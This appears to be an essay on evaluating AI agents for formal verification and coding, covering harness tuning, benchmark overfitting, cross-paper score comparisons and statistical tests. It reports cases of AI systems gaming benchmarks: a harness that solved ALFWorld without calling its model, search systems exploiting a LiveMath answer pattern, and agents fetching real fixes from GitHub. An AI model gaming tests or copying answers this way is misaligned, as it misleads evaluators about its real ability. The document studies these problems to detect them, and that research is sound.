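The Terminal-Bench study also found that harness search clearly helped in ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to discover the rules and goals of unfamiliar visual games by playing them. The score rewards completing levels with few actions compared with a human player. Each run had a budget of 2,000 actions. One version of the agent kept its harness fixed, and the other could revise its memory, instructions and tools as it played.

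| Games and model | Fixed harness | Revised harness |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 77.5 |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 38.2 |
| EdgeBench games, Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| EdgeBench games, GPT-5.4 | 45.9 | 49.8 |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores rose by about 80%. The agents wrote tools for themselves, including one that compared successive frames of a game to see what had changed. The EdgeBench games, which include managing a theme park and exploring dungeons, had a 12-hour limit. The average improvement on them was about 11%.

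The researchers suggest that search helped because the games were difficult, unlike what the models had seen before, and gave detailed feedback during play. On Terminal-Bench, the models already solved most tasks with a command line, so a better harness could help less. The two experiments also measured different things. In the games, the agent revised its harness for the game it was playing, and nobody tested whether the result would help with another game. Revising a harness for one game is a legitimate way to solve a hard task, but it doesn't show that the harness is better for general use.

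Nearly all the evidence on automated harness search comes from tasks where tests, answer keys or game scores decide success, rather than formal verifiers. A verifier's list of failed obligations gives detailed feedback, as the games do, so search might help more on hard Dafny tasks than it did on Terminal-Bench. However, even a fixed specification and an audit wouldn't stop a harness from storing proofs that are useful only on one benchmark.

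### Dividing a gain into three parts

In *HARNESS-DELTA ATTRIBUTION*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimate where the gain from a tuned harness comes from. Their method uses four scores on the same tasks. The first two come from running the baseline and tuned harnesses unchanged. The third comes from running the baseline with as much computation as the tuned harness uses, for example by giving it more attempts. The fourth comes from running the tuned harness after removing any shortcuts found in it.

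Let *S* be the score of each version. The three parts are

T = S(baseline with equal compute) − S(baseline)

O = S(tuned) − S(tuned with shortcuts removed)

G = S(tuned with shortcuts removed) − S(baseline with equal compute)

*T* is the gain that extra computation alone would have produced, *O* is the gain from the detected shortcuts, and *G* is the rest. The three add up to the total gain because the two intermediate scores cancel.

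Suppose the baseline scores 40 and the tuned harness scores 70. The baseline rises to 48 when given the same compute as the harness, and the harness falls to 55 when the evaluator removes shortcuts from it.

| Part | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Extra compute, *T* | 48 − 40 | 8 |
| Detected overfitting, *O* | 70 − 55 | 15 |
| Unexplained, *G* | 55 − 48 | 7 |
| Whole gain | 70 − 40 | 30 |

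Only 7 of the 30 points might reflect a better harness. Ding and colleagues treat *O* as a lower bound on overfitting and *G* as an upper bound on general improvement, because the audit may have missed some shortcuts. In their procedure, an AI agent proposes how to match the compute and which shortcuts to remove, and a person reviews both proposals.

The bounds depend on removing the shortcuts without damaging the rest of the system. If deleting a table of stored proofs also breaks a useful search tool, the points lost without the tool will be wrongly counted as overfitting. Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a shortcut, so an evaluator should publish the list of removed parts with the score.

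### Where the gains came from

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search system. The gain on the search tasks was statistically significant in 21 of them. On average, detected overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra compute for 14%. Together they made up more than half the gain in 14 of the 21 settings.

The share of the gain due to overfitting varied widely between benchmarks. It averaged about 85% in the 13 significant settings that used ALFWorld, a simulated household in text, or LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics test. In the five that used SWE-bench Verified, it averaged about 5%. SWE-bench Verified is the closest of the four benchmarks to program verification, so the 54% figure is a poor estimate of how much overfitting to expect from a tuned Dafny harness.

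The most extreme case was on ALFWorld. The search started with a 66-line harness for a 0.8-billion-parameter model, which solved none of the search tasks, and ended with a 503-line harness that solved them all. The new harness never called the model. It recognised the benchmark's fixed sentence patterns, looked up where each of 47 objects was likely to be, and followed stored recipes, such as heating things in the microwave. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, had written this harness during the search.

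Some of the controller's contents are ordinary knowledge about kitchens that a household robot might reasonably use. However, the result does not measure the small model's ability, since the model took no part. The Dafny equivalent would be a harness that recognises common methods and inserts complete proofs. Those proofs would be genuine, but the harness would be little help to a user with an unfamiliar method. An evaluator should therefore record the number of model calls per task and examine any solution that needed none.

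A large value of *G* doesn't guarantee that the gain will carry over to new tasks. For two of the models on SWE-bench Verified, the method attributed none of the gain to shortcuts or extra compute, which left 100% of it unexplained. Yet both tuned harnesses did worse than the baseline on held-out tasks. Their gains on the search tasks may have come from undetected overfitting or from choosing the luckiest of many versions.

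Choosing the harness on validation tasks helped only partly. It raised the score on the test tasks in 10 of 16 settings and lowered it in the other 6. In 14 of the 16, the gain on the test tasks was still smaller than the original gain on the search tasks.

### Shortcuts that held-out tasks miss

The controller that never called its model also did almost perfectly on held-out ALFWorld tasks, even though Ding and colleagues had kept several kinds of task out of the search set. Testing on new tasks can't reveal a shortcut if the shortcut also works on those tasks.

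LiveMath had the same problem. In 21 of its 35 search questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved, and this option was always right. Three search systems found the pattern and instructed the agent to choose that option. On the 124 test questions, one tuned agent answered all 53 questions that contained the option correctly, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall score of 60% would have looked like reasonable mathematical ability.

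Zhu and colleagues call this a benchmark-wide shortcut, as opposed to one that applies to a particular task. To detect it, they keep the tasks the same and change how the benchmark presents them. They then compare the tuned harness's lead over the initial harness before and after the change:

lost gain = (tuned − initial, original format) − (tuned − initial, changed format)

Both harnesses have to run in both formats because the new format may be harder to read. If both scores fall by the same amount, the formula gives zero.

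Their clearest result comes from 208 invented accounting tasks with known shortcuts. The table shows the percentage of these tasks solved by the initial harness and by one tuned with a system called HarnessEvolve.

| Harness | Shortcuts present | Shortcuts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 81.9 | 15.2 |
| Tuned | 93.6 | 18.3 |
| Gain from tuning | 11.7 | 3.0 |

About three-quarters of the gain disappeared without the shortcuts, although the tuned harness had done very well on held-out tasks in the original format. The initial harness depended on the shortcuts too, since its score fell by more than 66 points without them. Comparing gains wouldn't reveal that dependence, so evaluators should also report each harness's score with and without the shortcuts.

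The evidence is much weaker on real software tasks. Zhu and colleagues used 21 held-out tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2, where hidden tests check each repair. They put tags around the bug report and reversed the order of the fields in each command's output. The reference solutions still passed, but HarnessEvolve's gain over the initial harness fell from 8.57 to 3.81 percentage points. With five attempts per task, the drop is five successes in 105 attempts, so it could easily be due to chance.

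Zhu and colleagues also built CHASE, a search system that uses such changes during tuning. One model proposes edits to the harness, and another looks for a format change that would remove the gain. If the loss persists on fresh tasks, later versions of the harness have to keep their gain in the new format. On the same 21 tasks, CHASE's gain fell only from 11.43 to 10.48 points. This comparison favours CHASE because it had already tuned its harness for that change, while HarnessEvolve had not.

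### Training with the verifier

The strongest evidence from formal verification comes from training, which raised the success rate of Ma and colleagues' 35-billion-parameter model from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out DafnyBench tasks where the agent writes both code and proof.

Ma and colleagues trained a model on 626 tasks and held out 124 for testing. They assigned each program to the training or test set using a hash, a number computed from the program's file path and specification. This kept both forms of a task, writing code and restoring annotations, in the same set. They also wanted to keep near-duplicates together, but the method probably didn't do that, because copies of an exercise in different files have different paths and would usually get different hashes. Each of the 782 programs ended up in its own group. If DafnyBench contains similar solutions to common exercises, the model may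 have been trained on some and tested on others.

The researchers also used the held-out tasks to choose which version of the model to report, testing it every five training steps and publishing the highest score. If a model's true success rate is 90%, its score on 124 tasks has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The highest score among ten equally good versions would overstate the true rate by about four points if their errors were independent, and by less if they tended to fail the same tasks. This can't account for a gain of 27 points, but it makes 93.5% a little too high as an estimate for new tasks.

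The SWE-Proof split is a harder test because it separates most tasks by software project. Of its 109 held-out tasks, 62 came from six projects that were absent from training, and the other 47 came from a large project that also appeared in training. The success rate for writing code and proof rose from 56.3% to 100%.

On DafnyBench, a model trained to imitate the reference proofs scored 53.2%, lower than before training. Another, trained in the same environment and for the same number of steps as the model that scored 93.5%, but without partial credit for incomplete proofs, scored 71.0%. Practice with the harness alone therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the rise to 93.5%.

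### Transfer to other suites and a new verifier

Ma and colleagues also tested their models on three sets of verified programs based on HumanEval, none of which they had used in training. They tested the DafnyBench model in Dafny and Verus, and the SWE-Proof model in Nagini. Verus and writing verified Rust programs were both new to the DafnyBench model. The table gives the results for writing code and proof.

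| Test suite | Before training | After training | Episodes with no submission before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-Dafny | 67.9% | 92.4% | 8.4% |
| HumanEval-Nagini | 40.7% | 54.4% | 11.0% |
| HumanEval-Verus | 17.2% | 36.6% | 2.2% |

The last column helps separate skill with the harness from skill at proving. After training, the models always submitted something. Even if every submission missing before training would have been correct, always submitting could explain at most 8.4 of the 24.5 points gained in Dafny and 2.2 of the 19.4 in Verus. In Nagini, it could explain up to 11.0 of the 13.7. The share of Nagini turns that the harness couldn't parse also fell from 27.6% to 7.8%, which left the agent more turns for its proof. Much of the Nagini gain could therefore come from using the harness better, and the gain could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.063).

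The Verus results are the best evidence of a more general skill. The model more than doubled its success rate after training, even though the share of its turns that were unreadable rose from 51.0% to 70.4%. It reached the turn limit in 91% of episodes, and Ma and colleagues think it was struggling with Rust and Verus syntax. On restoring annotations, however, its success rate rose only from 9.5% to 13.1%, a difference that could easily be chance with 84 tasks.

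All these tests kept the same actions, turn limit and style of feedback. They show that some of the improvement carries over to new programs and a new verifier, but not whether it carries over to another harness. To find out, an evaluator could run the versions of the model from before and after training in a harness with different tool names and a different action format, and compare the gain with the one in the original harness.

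### A test plan for a tuned Dafny agent

Suppose a developer has tuned an agent and wants to test it on the 196 tasks in version 1.1 of the Dafny benchmark described earlier. The developer claims that the agent is better at writing verified Dafny programs, not just at using one harness.

1. Before tuning starts, write down the claim and the parts of the environment that users can rely on. The Dafny version might be fixed, for example, while the order of lemmas in a file is not.
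2. Keep the 196 test tasks away from everyone involved in tuning. Use other tasks for search and validation. Put programs from the same project on the same side, and look for near-duplicates by comparing specifications after replacing all names with standard ones.
3. Choose the prompt, harness and model checkpoint using only the validation tasks. Then freeze the system, and record how many versions the developer tried.
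4. Read the tuned prompt and harness for task names, stored proofs and rules that depend on the file layout. Make a copy without them, and check on the validation tasks that its other tools still work.
5. Prepare a second format for the test tasks. Rename methods and variables, reorder independent declarations, and change the layout of the verifier's report. Each reference proof must still verify within the time limit, because even harmless changes can slow a solver down.
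6. Run the versions in the table with the same $5 cap per task. The stopping rule on the configuration sheet already makes every version continue until it succeeds or reaches a limit, so the untuned agent can use as much money as the tuned one.

The results might look like this.

| Version | Format | Solved, out of 196 |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | Original | 110 |
| Tuned | Original | 140 |
| Tuned, shortcuts removed | Original | 131 |
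| Untuned | Changed | 108 |
| Tuned | Changed | 124 |

The five runs would cost at most $4,900. Tuning let the system solve 30 more tasks in the original format and 16 more in the changed one, so 14 tasks of the gain depended on the format. With the known shortcuts removed, it solved nine fewer tasks. The evaluator shouldn't add the nine to the 14, because a rule that depends on file layout could account for some of both losses. The developer can reasonably claim a gain of about 16 tasks across formats, subject to the normal variation between runs.

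If the developer trained the model, the evaluator should also run the trained and untrained versions in a different harness, and on a small set of Verus tasks if the claim extends beyond Dafny. If the developer uses any of the test results for further tuning, the 196 tasks are no longer held out. The next evaluation needs new tasks and should report their results separately, because a combined score could rise even if performance on the new tasks fell.

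## Comparing results across models, harnesses and papers

Evaluators often compare a new agent with scores from other papers because rerunning other systems is expensive. Three recent DafnyBench scores are close but not directly comparable: 92.7% from Breen and colleagues, 96% from Bursuc and colleagues, and 93.5% from Ma and colleagues. The models did different work on different tasks, and the 96% is not the score of any single system.

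### Three DafnyBench scores

| Score | What the model wrote | Tasks | Budget per task | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92.7% | Annotations only | All 782 | Up to 20 attempts by AxDafny, running Gemini 3.1 Pro | AxDafny's program passed |
| 96% | Annotations only | All 782 for three models, samples for four others | Up to ten attempts by each model | Any of the seven models succeeded |
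| 93.5% | Code and annotations | 124 held out from training | One episode of up to 20 turns, with a proof-writing helper | The trained model's program passed, at its best checkpoint |

Bursuc and colleagues exaggerate progress when they describe a rise from 68% to 96% in about a year, because the 68% came from one model, Claude 3 Opus, and the 96% pools answers from several. A task could receive up to 70 answers before it counted as a failure. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, solved 89.2%. Tan, who ran the new test, kept the original prompts and acceptance rules, so the fair comparison is 68% with 89.2%.

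Even the single-model scores depend on the setup. GPT-5 scored only 72.0%, partly because its long reasoning hit a limit of about 8,200 tokens per answer.

AxDafny's 92.7% and Opus 4.1's 89.2% are the most comparable results from different papers. Both systems were tested on restoring annotations in all 782 tasks. The gap is 3.5 points, but Breen and colleagues report a lead of 6.5 points over the best earlier result because their table leaves out the 89.2%. AxDafny also used a newer model and had 20 attempts, compared with 10 for Opus 4.1. It had solved 85.3% of the tasks by its fifth attempt, so its score after ten was between 85.3% and 92.7%, a range that includes Opus 4.1's score. The published results therefore don't show that AxDafny's design is better than a plain repair loop.

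Small differences in the rules can change a score by as much as that gap. When Breen and colleagues let GPT-5.5 add helper lemmas as well as annotations, its score rose from 88.9% to 92.0%.

The 93.5% has no close match in the other two papers. Bursuc and colleagues also asked models to write both code and proof for 443 tasks derived from DafnyBench, and Opus 4.1 solved 67.0% of them in five attempts. Their paper therefore contains two DafnyBench scores for Opus 4.1, 22 points apart. To create the 443 tasks, the researchers split long files into single methods and removed files that contained no methods, which changed the mix of tasks. According to *DafnyPro* (2026), 600 of the original 782 programs contain loops, so nearly a quarter need no loop invariant.

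For restoring annotations, AxDafny's 92.7% is best compared with Claude Opus 4.7's 95.4% (123 of 129 held-out tasks) in Ma and colleagues' harness. The 95% interval for the Opus score is roughly 90% to 98%, which includes AxDafny's score, so we can't rank the two. Ma and colleagues also describe removing termination measures and lemma calls, while the original benchmark removes only assertions and invariants, so their version may be harder.

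Comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons across papers, but they may not carry over to other tasks. In AxDafny, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than GPT-5.5 at restoring annotations (92.7% against 88.9%). On 100 easy contest problems, where the model also had to write the code, GPT-5.5 produced verified solutions to 86 and Gemini to 77.

### Dafny, Verus and Lean

The vericoding benchmark's rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean are pooled too. Bursuc and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of nine models solved it, usually with five attempts each. The table also gives the rate for the best single model, which was Opus 4.1 in Dafny and GPT-5 in the other languages. The last four rows give pooled rates for tasks from particular sources.

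| Tasks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources, pooled | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| All sources, best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| VerifiedCogen, originally Verus programs | 95.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| HumanEval, small Python tasks | 93.2% | 26.1% | 8.1% |
| APPS, programming problems | 83.0% | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| BigNum, arithmetic on very large numbers | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |

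Dafny has the highest rate for all eight sources, including the four not shown, but the order of Verus and Lean varies. Verus is clearly ahead for four sources, Lean is ahead for two, and they are almost level for the other two.

The Lean average also depends heavily on which tasks it includes. It leaves out the 4,006 FVAPPS tasks, which Bursuc and colleagues report separately because those tasks have weaker specifications. The models solved 41.8% of them, and including them would raise the Lean rate to about 36%. A quarter of the included Lean tasks use a new way of writing specifications, and the models solved only 7.6% of these. Without these tasks, the rate would be about 33%. The Lean versions of HumanEval come from *Clever*, where the later audit found that about half the references were wrong.

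Translation caused further differences. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful programs for each language and source. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations. Many of the weak specifications were in Verus, so the Verus success rate may be higher than it would be on the intended tasks.

AlgoVeri avoids most of these problems by using matching specifications across languages. Zhao and colleagues report that Gemini-3 Flash solved 40.3% of the 77 tasks in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean, counting only programs that also passed the language-model judge's review. A weaker specification or an easier set of problems in one language can't explain these gaps.

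Almost every model in that study also did best in Dafny. The exception is Devstral-2, which solved 6.1% of tasks in Dafny and 7.3% in Verus with one chain of repairs, but did better in Dafny with ten. Gemini solved 19 tasks in Verus and 6 in Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex solved 9 in each, though before the judge's review it had verified 18 in Lean and 11 in Verus. Both benchmarks therefore support the claim that models from 2025 and early 2026 generally did best in Dafny, but neither supports a general ranking of Verus and Lean.

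Zhao and colleagues argue that easy tasks inflated earlier success rates of over 80% in Dafny. Some of the gap between the vericoding benchmark's 82% and Gemini's 40.3% comes from pooling, because the 82% combines the results of several models. The best single model on that benchmark solved 67.5%, which narrows the gap from about 42 points to 27, though the two figures still come from different models.

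Aligning specifications across languages can also distort the comparison. To keep the meaning the same, Zhao and colleagues avoid recursive definitions in their dynamic-programming specifications and state directly that no other solution is better. A Lean programmer would often choose a recursive definition because it suits a proof by induction. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the shared style may be unnatural in Lean, but accept this to keep the comparison controlled. Some of Lean's low rate may therefore come from specifications that a Lean user wouldn't write.

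The same specification can also require different work in different languages. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, while Verus programs use Rust's fixed-width integers, which must be proved not to overflow. The same number of repair rounds can provide different amounts of help, too. As Bursuc and colleagues point out, a person writing Lean sees the state of the proof continuously, but their models saw it only after each attempt.

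To learn which language an agent should use, an evaluator could add a second condition in which experts write each specification in the natural style of its language and prove it equivalent to the aligned one. If Lean's rate rises, the difference measures how much alignment lowered it.

### The dispute over harness effects

A score also depends on the harness used. Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters, and nearly all the evidence comes from coding tasks graded by tests, without a formal verifier.

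*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that for long tasks and models of similar strength, the harness often matters at least as much as the model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points, while six leading models in the standard harness were only 4.9 points apart. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another.

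*Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) collected nine leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. The scores ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in a harness called ForgeCode. Random variation can't explain that gap, because both scores had margins of error of less than three points.

Leaderboard gaps are hard to interpret, however. Developers submit harnesses they have tuned for the benchmark, and the settings may differ in other ways, such as how long the model reasons. Comparing the harness gap with the spread of six leading models also somewhat understates how much the choice of model matters, because the top six tend to score close together.

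In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) reran the same model in the same harness, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. They tested seven models in three harnesses. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with several tools and long prompts, while mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a command line. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted the 445 others. The agents had no internet access because, in early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

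Liu and Han measured the flip rate, the share of tasks that pass in one run and fail in another.

| What changed between two runs | Median flip rate on the 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

Switching harnesses changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. The tasks that only one harness solved also varied between runs. For two Qwen models, the researchers looked at tasks that exactly one of a pair of harnesses solved in each of two runs. The same harness solved the task both times in five cases, and the other harness solved it the second time in seven.

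Equal flip rates don't prove equal scores, since most of the flips could go in one direction. So Liu and Han also calculated intervals for the score difference between harnesses. On the larger task set, 8 of 12 comparisons had a 90% interval entirely within 5 points of zero. Averaged over four models, Claude Code was 0.2 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

There were clear exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses on the larger set, probably because of a limit on the length of each response. When a response was cut off, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended with a cut-off response, and all but one of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. On the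 larger set, the same two harnesses were less than two points apart.

Zhang and colleagues provide a useful way to describe these results. They divide the variation in scores into a part due to the model, a part due to the harness, and an interaction, which covers harnesses that suit some models better than others. Their formula has no term for reruns, so if each combination runs only once, random variation gets mixed into the other parts. A fuller version is

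variance of scores = model + harness + interaction + rerun variation

Liu and Han found little evidence that any one harness is better for every model, but they did find strong interactions between model and harness in a few cases. Their result applies to three mature harnesses that all worked properly. They cite another study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, a gap that rerun variation does not explain.

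The harness may matter more for agents that use a verifier than it did in Liu and Han's study, where every harness could run ordinary commands. A proof harness may or may not let the model search a library or see which obligation failed. In Moalla and colleagues' Lean tests, removing such tools lowered scores by 14 to 20 points. I expect two good Dafny harnesses with the same tools and feedback to give about the same scores, but nobody has run Liu and Han's experiment with a formal verifier.

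### How large a difference a test can detect

The flip rate also determines how many tasks an evaluation needs. With a 13% flip rate, two runs on 45 tasks disagree on about six. The difference would be barely significant if all six favoured the same harness, and far from significant if only five did. Liu and Han calculate that an evaluation with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

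A rough formula gives the difference that one run per agent can detect four times in five:

detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(f / n)

Here *f* is the flip rate and *n* is the number of tasks. For 445 tasks and a flip rate of 0.13, the formula gives 4.8 points. It is too optimistic for very small sets, such as the 45 hard tasks.

Flip rates for verifier tasks may be higher. In three runs of Verus-SpecGym, GPT-5.3 Codex passed 40.8% of tasks at least once but not every time. When one run of three differs from the others, two of the three pairs disagree, so the average flip rate was two-thirds of 40.8%, or about 27%. That is twice the median for Liu and Han's hard tasks, even though the average score hardly changed between runs.

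On the 196-task Dafny benchmark from the earlier examples, the smallest detectable difference would be about 7 points at a flip rate of 13% and 10 points at 27%. The tuned agent gained 16 tasks, or 8.2 points, in the changed format, and a single run might easily miss a gain of that size.

Averaging three runs of each agent reduces the smallest detectable difference by a factor of √3, from 7 points to about 4, if rerun variation is the only reason for the flips. But more runs can't correct for a narrow choice of tasks, because an agent may do well on those 196 tasks and worse on others.

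The evaluator should choose the number of runs in advance. In Liu and Han's first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a significant difference even after correction for multiple comparisons. Someone who had done only the second run would have reported a harness effect, but over both runs the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

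### A paired test on 161 tasks

Suppose two agents attempt the same 161 tasks. Agent A alone solves 14 of them, agent B alone solves 6, and they either both succeed or both fail on the other 141. A leads by 8 tasks, or 5 percentage points.

McNemar's exact test uses only the 20 tasks on which the agents differ. If the agents were equally good, each of those tasks would be equally likely to favour A or B, like 20 tosses of a fair coin. The chance that B wins six or fewer is

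[C(20, 0) + C(20, 1) + … + C(20, 6)] / 2²⁰ = 60,460 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.058

If two agents get different results on 20 tasks and A leads 14 to 6, the evidence that A is better is weak. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance with probability about 0.12, or about once in nine comparisons. This is double the one-sided probability, because the evaluator didn't know before seeing the results which agent would lead. With 20 differing tasks, the usual threshold of 0.05 requires a split of at least 15 to 5.

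A high *p* doesn't show that the agents are equal. An approximate 95% interval for A's lead runs from −0.4 to 10.4 points, so A could be much better or very slightly worse. To claim that two agents are about equal, an evaluator should decide how large a difference would matter and check that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero, as Liu and Han did with their 5-point limit.

Pairing results by task makes the comparison more precise. If A solved 87 tasks and B solved 79, a test that ignored which tasks each solved would give an interval about twice as wide.

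The test also isn't affected by tasks that neither agent can solve. If an audit removed 61 of those, A's lead would grow from 5 points (8 tasks in 161) to 8 points (8 in 100), but the *p* value would still be 0.12. Changing the denominator, as in the *Clever* audit, can make a gap look larger without adding any evidence.

Papers rarely publish results for each task, but the totals sometimes limit how strong the evidence for a difference can be. On Ma and colleagues' 124 tasks for writing code and proof, their trained model solved 116 and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 121. The evidence for Opus would be strongest if it solved every task the trained model did and five more. Even that 5-to-0 split would give a *p* of 0.06, so the gap isn't significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, whichever tasks each model solved.

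Opus was clearly better at restoring annotations, however. It solved 123 of 129 tasks, and the trained model solved 99. The evidence for Opus would be weakest if the trained model had solved all six tasks that Opus missed. In that case, Opus alone would have solved 30 tasks and the trained model alone would have solved 6, and *p* would still be below 0.0001.

These calculations treat tasks as independent, but Bursuc and colleagues found that 42% of their DafnyBench-derived tasks in Dafny were near-duplicates. An agent that can prove one of five similar sorting routines will probably prove the others, so the test will count one advantage five times. An evaluator can avoid this by grouping similar tasks and resampling whole groups when calculating the interval.

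### Score against cost

Agents with similar pass rates can use very different numbers of tokens. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, once each. For each model, the harnesses' pass rates were at most 8 percentage points apart. But the OpenCode harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the Goose harness. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the figures were 1,147,740 and 28,142, including tokens spent on failed tasks.

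Part of that gap may come from how the harnesses count tokens. Goose's total is about 13,000 tokens per task, or 720 per turn. That is less than the roughly 800 tokens of instructions and tool definitions that even the lightest harness in Liu and Han's study sent with each step, and an agent normally also resends the conversation at every turn. Goose probably didn't count everything it sent. Totals can therefore be incomplete, although Vats and Golev consider the ratio reliable because it uses them.

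Token counts are also a poor measure of cost. Most of the extra tokens in a long conversation are cached input, which is cheaper, so the bill grows more slowly than the token count, contrary to Vats and Golev's suggestion that 40 times as many tokens means 40 times the bill. In Liu and Han's study, one provider charged 29% of the normal input price for cached input and another charged 3%. At each provider's prices, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for GLM-5.3-Flash. With that model, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

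A harness with shorter instructions doesn't always use fewer tokens. Mini-SWE-agent sends the shortest instructions, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens.

A curve of score against cost shows these trade-offs better than a single score. One run with a spending cap gives the score at every smaller cap, provided the agent can't see its budget. The results for two hypothetical Dafny agents might look like this.

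| Spending cap per task | Simple loop | Elaborate harness |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 38% | 21% |
| $1 | 47% | 38% |
| $2 | 54% | 55% |
| $5 | 58% | 68% |

The elaborate harness scores 10 points higher than the simple loop at $5 per task but 17 points lower at $0.50, so neither is better in general. A paper that reported only the $5 result would mislead someone who planned to spend 50 cents per task. The evaluator should choose one or two caps for the paired test in advance, because if enough caps are tested, some gap will look significant by chance.

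A larger budget can change a comparison between models. In Breen and colleagues' results on DafnyBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.5 by 14 points (68.5% to 54.6%) with a single answer per task. In the full repair loop, the gap was 4 points.

A plot of several agents also shows which ones are worse than another agent on one measure and no better on the other. In Vats and Golev's study, OpenCode and the OpenHands harness had the same pass rates, but OpenCode used more tokens, so it was the worse choice on those two measures.

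### What to report

Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require the versions of the model, harness, environment and task set with every submission. For an agent that uses a verifier, a reader also needs to know what the model had to write and how the evaluator counted successes. A useful report includes:

- what the model received and what it wrote, with the number of tasks and any the evaluator left out
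- the exact model, reasoning setting, harness, prompts, verifier version and time limit
- the limits on attempts, turns and spending, and any helper models
- whether the score comes from one run, the best of several, or a pool of models
- at least one rerun of each agent, with the flip rate
- for each comparison, the number of tasks that each agent alone solved, with an interval for the difference
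- the average cost per task, including failures, and the score at several spending caps
- a file with the result and cost of every attempt, so that others can run their own paired tests
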